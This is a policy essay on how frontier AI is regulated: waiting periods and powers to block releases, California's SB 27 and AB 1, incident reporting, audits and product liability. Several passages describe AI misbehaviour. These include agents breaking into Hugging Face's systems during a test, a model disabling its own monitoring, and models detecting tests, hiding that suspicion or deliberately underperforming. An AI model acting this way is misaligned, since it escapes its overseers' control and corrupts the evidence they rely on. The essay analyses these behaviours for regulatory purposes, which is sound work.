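American merger law falls between requiring permission and allowing self-certification. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days. They can then go ahead unless the government persuades a court to stop them. A slow or understaffed agency therefore cannot hold up a deal indefinitely, but it may let a harmful one through.

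Frontier AI laws require developers to give notice of a release but don't impose a waiting period. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report "at or before" the deployment of a new or substantially modified model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule. A developer can therefore comply by publishing the report and the model at the same time. The report is useful to customers and researchers, but thousands of people may have downloaded the model's weights by the time an official reads it.

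A waiting period before release, even a short one, would help most with open-weight models. But it would achieve little unless the agency had staff who could assess a model in that time and a legal way to stop a release that worried them.

### Forbidding unreasonable releases

SB 1047 would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but developers would not have needed anyone's permission to release a model. The New York Legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. The original RAISE bill prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The 2026 rewrite replaced the ban with duties modelled on SB 53, plus the disclosure statement of names and addresses.

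Under a ban of this kind, the developer first decides whether a system can be released. If the state's Attorney General disagrees, the state has to sue and prove that the risk was unreasonable, using the developer's test records, expert witnesses and any other evidence it can obtain. Careful developers therefore don't have to wait for an official's approval, though reckless ones face penalties even if nobody has yet been hurt.

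The term "unreasonable" weakens such a ban because a developer would have to guess how a court would interpret the word, with the effects that Kolstad and colleagues described. An Attorney General also could not stop the release of a dangerous model without knowing about it beforehand, which is one reason to combine the ban with a duty to assess and report risks.

### Stopping a particular release

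A power to block lets the government stop releases that concern it without intervening in most others. In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a bill that would create such a power. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override some state laws.

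The negotiators were John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs its Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not settled how much power the government would have, and Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they had published no text. Much depends on whether a block stays in force while a developer challenges it in court. If it does, the developer bears the cost of delay, and a government with a weak case can still hold up a product for months. If the block lifts as soon as the developer sues, the developer could publish the model's weights before a judge has considered the case.

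According to Stan, the main dispute is over who runs the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called for scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October Cantwell unveiled her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier for victims to sue developers. If government scientists had to test models, the government would no longer have to rely on the company's own evidence. But requiring a test would not by itself require a model to pass, so a law would still have to specify who can stop a model that does badly.

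Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including those in which a model gives weapons help that is not publicly available, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

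Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, based on a preliminary judgement. The Secretary must first have given the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. After the order is served, the developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to rule. The provisional order expires by 15 April, so a Secretary who rules on 10 April and wants to keep the restriction has five days to issue a final order, which requires a full written finding. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.

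At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, although an official chosen by the Secretary may conduct the hearing. Until there is a final order, which in the example could take more than six weeks, the developer can challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. The case then goes to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and the restriction stays in force unless the court suspends it. The judge can overturn a final order only if it is unlawful, "arbitrary, capricious" or an abuse of discretion, so a developer cannot win merely by persuading the judge that the model is probably safe.

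Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten years in prison. In return, developers would get some protection from improvised action, because no other part of the federal government, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk by any other means.

The word "imminent" limits this power considerably. A model that might help a terrorist build a weapon next year may not qualify, even if its developer is about to publish the weights and it will be too late to act next month. The definition includes an "impending" risk, and a court might accept that an irreversible release makes a later danger impending, but the Secretary could not rely on that interpretation.

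A third federal proposal includes a similar emergency power. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The proposal was still an outline in November 2026, and its sponsors were asking for comments before finishing the bill.

### Banning a kind of AI altogether

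The EU bans some uses of AI outright. The European Commission lists nine, including social scoring and scraping online images to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The omnibus added the ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and takes effect in December 2026. Investigators can observe the banned practices, so regulators do not have to predict what a model might do.

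The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would instead ban AI that reaches a certain level of ability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed it in September 2026. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the ban would be permanent and that a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would police the industry. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause the development of advanced AI.

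An outright ban makes sense if a single failure would be catastrophic and nobody can say what evidence would show that a system was safe. Under a ban, no developer could argue that its own superintelligence was the exception. But it is hard to define which systems to ban. A narrow definition may apply only after somebody has built the dangerous system, while a broad one that lists precursor traits avoids this problem but may cover products that people already use safely, a complaint made in Reason's headline. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

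### What counts as release

Nearly all these designs depend on a definition of release. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 define it in much the same way, and both exclude access that a developer gives mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A private trial with ten paying customers would normally count as a release, but a month of testing by an outside laboratory would not, even if the laboratory had fuller access than any customer.

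A model can also be released more than once. The FRONTIER Act treats a significant change in how a developer deploys a model as a substantial modification if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include publishing the weights and letting customers fine-tune the model. A developer that sells access through an API and publishes the weights a year later may therefore need two reports. This is sensible, because safeguards that work on the developer's servers may fail once other people can alter the model.

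A rule that applies only at release does not cover a model that outsiders never get access to. China's Measures expressly exempt organisations that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public. But a model can cause harm before its release. Thieves can steal the weights, and a model can get out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer can also use an unreleased model to design a much more capable one, without any outsider having seen either.

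A strict release rule might even make the problem worse. If a developer must wait months for approval to release a model but can use it internally without approval, it has a reason to keep its best model to itself and release a weaker one. That may protect the public from misuse by customers, but it leaves the most capable system with the people under the strongest competitive pressure to use it quickly, and it gives outsiders less chance to find its faults.

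SB 1047's ban covered most internal use. The FRONTIER Act would require the same regular summaries of internal risks as SB 53, but at federal level. It would also extend the verifiers' work and the emergency orders to internal use. Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, though, a developer could use a new model internally straight away unless the government stepped in.

### California's plan to slow research inside the company

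On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would restrict internal use directly. Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, is one of its sponsors. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the bill is meant to limit the computing power developers devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones.

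*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two main limits, both starting on 1 April 2027. The limits apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

One limit is a cap on the share of a developer's computing power that can go to frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. Becker has not yet chosen the percentage. Suppose it is 40 per cent, and a developer uses 60 units of computing power for research, 30 for customers and 10 for safety. The developer would have to move 20 units from research to other work, or keep all 60 and expand its other work from 40 units to 90. The cap allows research to grow as long as the rest of the business grows too, and it restricts a company with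 few customers more than one with many.

The other limit is a waiting period, whose length is also still blank. During this period, which starts when a developer last changes a model's weights, the developer could train and evaluate the model, sell it to customers and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier research. Developers usually use a model in their own research before customers get it. Under this rule, if the period were three months and the developer finished the model on 1 June, customers could have it that day, but the developer's researchers could not use it to automate frontier research until September.

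From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could tighten these limits, delay internal use further or require a minimum share of computing power for reducing risks. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Its evidence would come largely from developers' monthly reports on how they divide their computing power.

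Supporters argue that no company can slow down alone. White quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who says that companies know basic safety practices would help but are unwilling to risk falling behind. A limit that applies to all the leading developers would reduce that risk, but they could still fall behind rivals that California cannot regulate.

Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, think it might gain up to a year for safety research and further legislation, though they call that estimate quite optimistic. They also find large loopholes. Both limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so a developer could do its research with smaller ones. Because training methods improve quickly, a new small model may be better than the older large models that the waiting period allows. An outside start-up could also use a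 developer's newest model for AI research immediately, and the results might reach the developer. The bill would not require independent checks of the monthly reports until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap begins.

These problems are serious. Legislators can lower or remove the exemption for small models, but distinguishing frontier research from ordinary engineering will remain hard when the same AI agent does both. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill as a risk worth taking in an urgent situation, though he expects some very good objections to its main provisions and says he would not have supported it a year earlier. He reports that an OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon has mixed feelings about it, partly because of the cap on computing shares. Another bill in the same Californian group would be even stricter. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark'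 AI bills* (2026) calls it a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

All of this is only a proposal, and the legislature will not begin work in earnest until 4 January 2027, less than three months before the limits would start. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* notes that a federal draft could conflict with some of the Californian requirements if Congress adopted it.

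### Can an American government license AI models?

A legal challenge to a licensing law in the United States would probably start with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from speaking until an official gives permission. If publishing a model is speech, requiring a licence to publish it looks like a prior restraint.

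The closest precedent is a 1990s case about encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish a program called Snuffle, and the government required a licence under its arms export rules. A district court agreed with Bernstein that software could be speech. Mark and Scher explain that the appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, and that its decision does not bind later courts. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text that people use it to write, but not its weights, which are numbers that a computer processes and nobody can read as a message.

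Mark and Scher work at organisations concerned with the dangers of AI and favour approval rules, so a developer's lawyers would no doubt put the case differently. Their main reply is that courts accept some licensing systems with proper procedural safeguards even where speech is involved, so it does not depend on whether model weights count as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to act within a short fixed time, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a court.

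Those safeguards are hard to reconcile with approval systems like the one for medicines, where the applicant has the burden of proof and review can be slow. They fit better with a power to block. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the Secretary, sets deadlines and directs the courts to act quickly, although a court that regarded model weights as speech might object to six weeks without ordinary judicial review. SB 27 is less exposed to such objections because it limits the use of computers and leaves researchers free to publish. A law that made AI research secret would be much more exposed, and Mark and Scher expect courts to allow one only if the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

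Another objection comes from the major questions doctrine in administrative law, under which an agency cannot claim a power of great economic and political importance unless Congress has clearly granted it. The Department of Commerce therefore could not simply start licensing models under an old statute. But Congress can pass a new one, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency power is about as explicit as such a grant could be.

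The slowness of rulemaking is a harder problem. American agencies generally have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect, and opponents can then sue. Mark and Scher regard these constraints as the largest obstacle to approving models, because AI may have changed by the time a rule is final. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its main rules and requires them to review the framework requirements every year. But it doesn't let them lower the computing threshold, only raise it. If smaller models become dangerous, as better training methods make likely, officials will have to ask Congress to lower it.

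Developers might also claim that a refusal deprived them of property without due process, meaning a fair procedure. Mark and Scher think this is a minor worry if the law makes clear what a developer is entitled to and from what point. A company that had spent $1 billion on training under a government permit might argue that the permit implied a right to sell the model. A law that licenses training and release separately should therefore state that permission to train a model does not include permission to release it.

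## How must developers assess risk before and after release?

To apply a release rule, such as a power to block dangerous models, a government needs evidence of what a model can do, and most of that evidence comes from the developer. Laws on frontier AI therefore require developers to assess risks before release and to continue afterward, because models change and customers find uses that nobody tested.

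The EU's main risk-assessment duty is in Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out a detailed procedure for meeting these requirements. Companies that sign the Code can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55, while those that refuse, as Meta did in 2025, must show this in some other way.

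The American laws require less. A California Assembly analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch". New York's RAISE Act now largely matches it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Illinois also followed California, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the state was the first to require independent safety audits. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties to publish a safety framework and have it audited begin a year later.

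| Step | Article 55 (binding) | Code of Practice (voluntary) | SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it (binding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify dangers | systemic risks | four named dangers, plus any others found | catastrophic risks |
| Set thresholds | no express rule | developer sets them | developer sets them |
| Test | state-of-the-art evaluation | outside evaluators too, with exceptions | as the developer's framework promises |
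| Decide | must reduce the risks | go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable | framework must explain how the developer decides |
| Document | must document adversarial testing | confidential report to the Commission | public report |
| Monitor use | must track serious incidents | yes | must have a way to spot critical incidents |
| Report incidents | without undue delay | fixed deadlines | fixed deadlines |
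| Reassess | no fixed interval | at least every six months for top models, with exceptions | yearly review of the framework |

### One assessment from start to finish

The Californian developer from the earlier example, with $2 billion in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, starts by listing the ways the model could do serious harm. If it has signed the Code, the list must include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. SB 53 covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A model that could subtly manipulate millions of voters would be a concern under the Code but probably not under SB 53.

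The developer next decides what level of ability would worry it. For cyberattacks, it might choose the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Fixing the threshold before testing makes it harder to explain away a bad result. But the developer could choose a threshold that it knows the model will not reach. The Code requires a safety margin, which is meant to limit this.

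Engineers then test the model on copies of real networks. Suppose it breaks into 6 out of 40. They repeat the test with the model's safeguards removed, since attackers may bypass them, and with better software tools, since a model's abilities depend partly on its tools. Under the Code, independent outside evaluators should also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

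Six successes exceed the threshold, so the developer adds safeguards. It might block suspicious requests and offer the model's full hacking skills only to security firms it has vetted. It then tests again to see what still gets through. A developer that follows the Code may go ahead only if it concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is the closest Europe comes to a release rule for general-purpose models, although the developer writes the criteria. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how test results affect its decision, but it does not forbid release after a bad result.

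The Commission receives a confidential report on the model, normally by the time of release, while California requires a public one that summarises the assessment and describes what outside evaluators did. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Code requires developers to assign responsibilities within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and providing assurance that the system works. Assigning these roles matters because a test result is of little use if nobody has the job of acting on it.

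After release, the developer can watch for misuse in the requests that reach its servers. If it has published open weights, it may see nothing. Even with a hosted model, it may not know that a hospital has connected the model to its patient records system. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that the industries using AI must therefore manage its risks alongside developers. This is a good argument for adding rules for hospitals and banks, but those rules would not help much with a model that escapes during testing, before any hospital or bank has used it.

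### Which incidents count?

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes: a person's death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights.

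California uses the term "critical safety incident". The statute, in AGORA's archive, defines it as any of the following:

- access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

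| Law | Ordinary deadline for a first report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois law | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

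The EU sets its deadlines in the Code and its penalties in the Act. California and Illinois shorten their deadlines to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law, and victims have no right to sue under it.

Most of these definitions require that someone was hurt or something was damaged, so a near miss can easily fall outside them. For example, if a developer that has signed the Code discovers that thieves have copied its model's weights, it must tell the Commission within five days. Under SB 53, a developer has nothing to report until the theft leads to death or injury, which may be months after the thieves got the model.

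Suppose a model escapes from a test and does $900 million of damage to other companies' computers without injuring anyone. The European definition covers this because it is serious harm to property. The damage is below California's $1 billion threshold, so the developer would probably have to report it there only if the model had also deceived the developer.

Sometimes neither definition applies. For example, an engineer might notice that a model has switched off its own monitoring during an ordinary task, and stop the model within ten minutes. Nothing has been damaged, so this is not a serious incident in the EU. In California, it counts only if the model used deception and the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first and has an obvious interest in deciding that the risk has not increased much.

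Near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes, which is why American pilots report theirs to a confidential system run by NASA. The original RAISE bill covered some near misses for AI. Developers would have had to report the theft of a model's weights, or a model acting without a user's request, if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 rewrite brought the law closer to California's.

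A broader definition has drawbacks too. If developers had to report every time a model disobeyed an instruction, a small state office would receive thousands of reports and might overlook the important ones. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) identifies how to sort incident reports as one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years, and also wants the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. A sensible compromise would be to require immediate reports of thefts, escapes and disabled monitoring, even if they caused no harm, and a periodic count of minor failures.

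### California's AB 1

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 to strengthen SB 53. She introduced it on 7 December 2026, the same day as SB 27. AB 1 is still a bill, so developers do not have to meet its requirements described below. Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign it if it passes.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the sponsor of AB 1, argues in her summary, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), that the public knows about recent losses of control mainly because companies chose to disclose them, and that it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's reporting threshold. AB 1 would extend reporting to incidents like those, giving developers 24 hours to report to the government, or one hour to tell an authority if lives were at imminent risk.

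A developer will not understand much about an incident after an hour, so the first report may be wrong. Mistakes are tolerable if officials treat the report as a warning and expect corrections. The Code already has developers report in stages, with a short first report, updates every four weeks while the problem continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. If a regulator punished developers for honest mistakes in a first report, their lawyers would remove any useful information before it was sent.

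AB 1 would also require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before release. Under SB 53, by contrast, the state might first learn of a risk from internal use in a summary three months after that use began. According to Newsweek, AB 1 would require developers to address severe threats as well as assess them, including recursive self-improvement.

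California would assign evaluators to work inside large developers. American regulators already station inspectors at nuclear power plants and examiners in the biggest banks. An evaluator who is there every day can ask why the company dropped a test, whereas an auditor who visits once a year may never learn that the test was planned. The arrangement also stops developers from choosing friendly evaluators. However, evaluators who spend years in one company may start to adopt its views, and the state would have to compete for evaluators with the companies they inspect.

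The bill would cover more companies. The threshold would fall to 10²⁵ operations, Mowshowitz reports, the same as in SB 27 and the EU. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, even if it had few sales, which would close a gap for start-ups. Mowshowitz endorses the bill, assuming its sponsors fix some technical problems. He also lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcome it, though their employers may not. AB 1 would give California emergency powers over dangerous models as well.

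### Who checks the developer's work?

For now, outside checks depend mostly on the developer's cooperation. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. If a company's framework promises to test for cyberattacks but sets the threshold far too high, the company can still pass by running the test and applying that threshold. New York originally passed a similar audit requirement, but the Center reports that the state dropped it after months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence.

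A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, but it may be worse in AI because there are so few frontier developers. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one, but an AI auditor with four clients might lose a quarter of its income by publishing a damning report, which might also put off the other three.

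*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers and that standard contracts prevent developers from shopping around for a favourable opinion. People who move between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before working on matters involving their former employer. The paper also calls for a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, and for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain business from compulsory audits, but the proposals would restrict those organisations too.

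An audit can also be independent but superficial. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits of the leading developers reach this second level soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels, the highest of which would rule out any significant deception by the company.

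The levels would make it harder for a developer to advertise a week of limited testing as a full investigation, but they would not stop an audit from going out of date. An audit can become misleading within days if the developer changes the model, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. An annual audit in Illinois could be a year out of date unless the auditor also reviewed major changes as they happened.

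California has started with rules for auditors. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that Governor Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, one on standards for verification organisations and one creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators inside the leading companies. Mowshowitz says AB 1 and SB 27 carry out the recommendations of the experts' report and in places go further.

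### What can a test result prove?

If a model breaks into a network during a test, the test proves that the model can do it. If the model fails, that is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have used poor instructions, given it too little time or missed a method that an attacker will later discover.

Even a well-designed test can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 tasks in which it could steal a password, and it never does. The developer can then be 95 per cent confident that the model would steal a password in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar tasks. If customers give the model a million such tasks a day, it could still steal almost 3,000 passwords a day. This calculation also assumes that customers' tasks resemble those in the test.

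That assumption fails if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, and models' output has sometimes included such suspicions. If a model suspected a test in 90 per cent of the 1,000 password tasks, only the other 100 would show how it behaves when it doesn't. Even if it stole nothing in those 100, developers could conclude only that it would steal in fewer than about 3 per cent of similar cases.

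A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may be pretending, or it may be behaving as it would anyway, and the result looks the same in either case. A model might also suspect a test without revealing this in the reasoning that evaluators can read, and then they would not know which results to discount. Tests of ability have a similar weakness, since a model could deliberately do badly at a dangerous task.

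The legal consequences depend on what the developer must prove. Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or misleads the public about its test results, but not merely because its tests missed a danger. Article 55 is more demanding because it refers to the state of the art. Evaluators now know that models can identify likely tests, so the Commission could argue that a developer that does not try to account for this is using outdated methods. Neither law treats a clean test as proof that a model is safe, and a bad result is stronger evidence in court than a clean one.

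### Cost, secrecy and premature standards

Developers object to the cost of these requirements. IBM and Meta argued that the original New York bill would impose unworkable burdens on small developers, PYMNTS reported. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that the bill would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models. A $500 million revenue cut-off has since replaced that threshold, and a $5 million assessment would cost a company at the cut-off only 1 per cent of its revenue. The objection is stronger against AB 1, which could cover a company that spends $100 million on research and has no revenue.

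Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, complain that state laws impose complex procedures whose costs fall far beyond the state's borders. Three nearly identical laws cost less to follow than three different ones, but a developer may still have to report the same incident to three states, and the shortest deadline in practice becomes the national one.

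A more serious concern is that a full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen would be useful to a terrorist, and details of training would be useful to competitors. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what they publish if they describe what kind of material they removed and why. Developers can reveal more with less danger by giving confidential access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. State evaluators working inside several rival companies would need similar restrictions, especially if they later took jobs in the industry.

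The last objection is that nobody yet knows which tests work. AEI prefers mandatory transparency for this reason, and Ziosi warns that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. By contrast, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance, including safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague alignment. The objection is persuasive against a law that prescribes a particular test, which models may soon learn to recognise, but much less so against incident reporting, because a developer can tell the government that its model has been stolen without a mature science of evaluation.

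## Who pays when an AI system causes harm?

Risk assessments, incident reports and fines do not compensate anyone. The hospital in the earlier example, whose records the AI system shut down, has to sue or threaten to sue to recover its losses. What it must prove depends on the kind of claim it brings.

### Carelessness and defects

In a negligence claim, the hospital has to prove that the company it is suing owed it a duty of care and breached that duty by acting carelessly, that the carelessness caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

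The duty is easiest to establish when someone suffers a physical injury that the company could have foreseen. Courts are more reluctant to recognize a duty when the loss is purely financial, because one mistake could then expose a company to claims from thousands of businesses. If the hospital has to cancel a week of operations but its computers still work, the developer may argue that it had no duty to protect the hospital's income.

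To prove a breach, the hospital must show what a reasonable developer would have done differently. This is hard if the model did something nobody predicted. But courts usually ask only whether a company could have foreseen the general kind of harm. A developer that knows its agents sometimes go beyond their instructions will struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable just because the agent found a new way in.

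Causation gets harder to prove as more companies become involved. The developer trained the model, the security firm adapted it and the bank connected it to its network, so each can blame the other two. If a criminal told the system to attack the hospital, all three could argue that the crime was the real legal cause. This argument is weaker when a company's conduct was careless because it created the risk of that crime. For example, if a hotel gives a guest's room key to a stranger who then steals from the room, the hotel can't easily put all the blame on the thief.

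The developer also holds most of the evidence, including test results, logs and any internal warnings. American claimants can demand these documents before trial if their claim survives an early challenge to its legal basis. Courts in much of Europe have traditionally given claimants far less access to such evidence.

In a product liability claim, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. According to *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, some jurisdictions hold a manufacturer responsible for a bad design only if a safer one was economically feasible. For a language model, the claimant might have to hire experts to show that different training or an extra safeguard would have prevented the harm without ruining the product. Such a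 claim is not much easier to prove than negligence. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), includes software in its definition of a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products.

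The Directive exempts free and open-source software only if its supplier acts outside any commercial activity. A student who publishes a small model as a hobby is therefore exempt. A company that publishes open weights probably isn't, because the Directive's definition of commercial supply includes giving a product away. In his guide *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian who builds his own apps, tentatively takes a similar view of free tools on a company's website.

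Only natural persons have a right to compensation under the Directive, so the hospital cannot claim under it. A patient injured by the failure could claim compensation from any of several companies.

| Company | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Maker of the finished system, or a company that sells it under its own name | the system is defective |
| Developer of a model inside the system | the model is defective and made the system defective |
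| Company that substantially modifies the system and supplies it again | it made the change outside the original manufacturer's control |
| Importer or authorised representative | the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Company that stores, packs or ships the product | the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there |
| Seller | the injured person cannot identify a liable company in the EU, and the seller fails to name one or its own supplier within a month |

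An online platform is in the same position as a seller if an average consumer would think the platform itself was selling the product (Welingelichte Kringen, *Wist een software-update je foto's?*, 2026).

The rule on modifications could apply to the security firm that fine-tuned the developer's model, even if the firm used too little computing power to count as a developer under the AI Act. The Directive relies on product safety rules to define a substantial modification. Where those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen and makes the product more dangerous. A cheap modification that turns an office assistant into a hacking tool might meet both conditions.

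Liability then depends largely on whether the developer agreed to the change. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service has probably consented to the change, so the product stays within its control and it remains liable as the manufacturer. It is less clear whether publishing weights under a licence that permits changes counts as consent to everything people do with the weights.

If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can then dispute who should bear it. A company also cannot reduce what it owes the victim because a third party contributed to the damage. For example, if a criminal harms a patient by exploiting a defect in a medical device, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation. But the patient must first prove the defect, and an AI model is not necessarily defective just because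 a criminal used it.

### Making a defect easier to prove

A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. The claimant has the burden of proof, but the Directive lightens it in two ways.

First, a claimant with enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can keep trade secrets confidential. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the raw evidence is something like long log files. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Belgium's government has acknowledged that this goes beyond existing Belgian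 rules.

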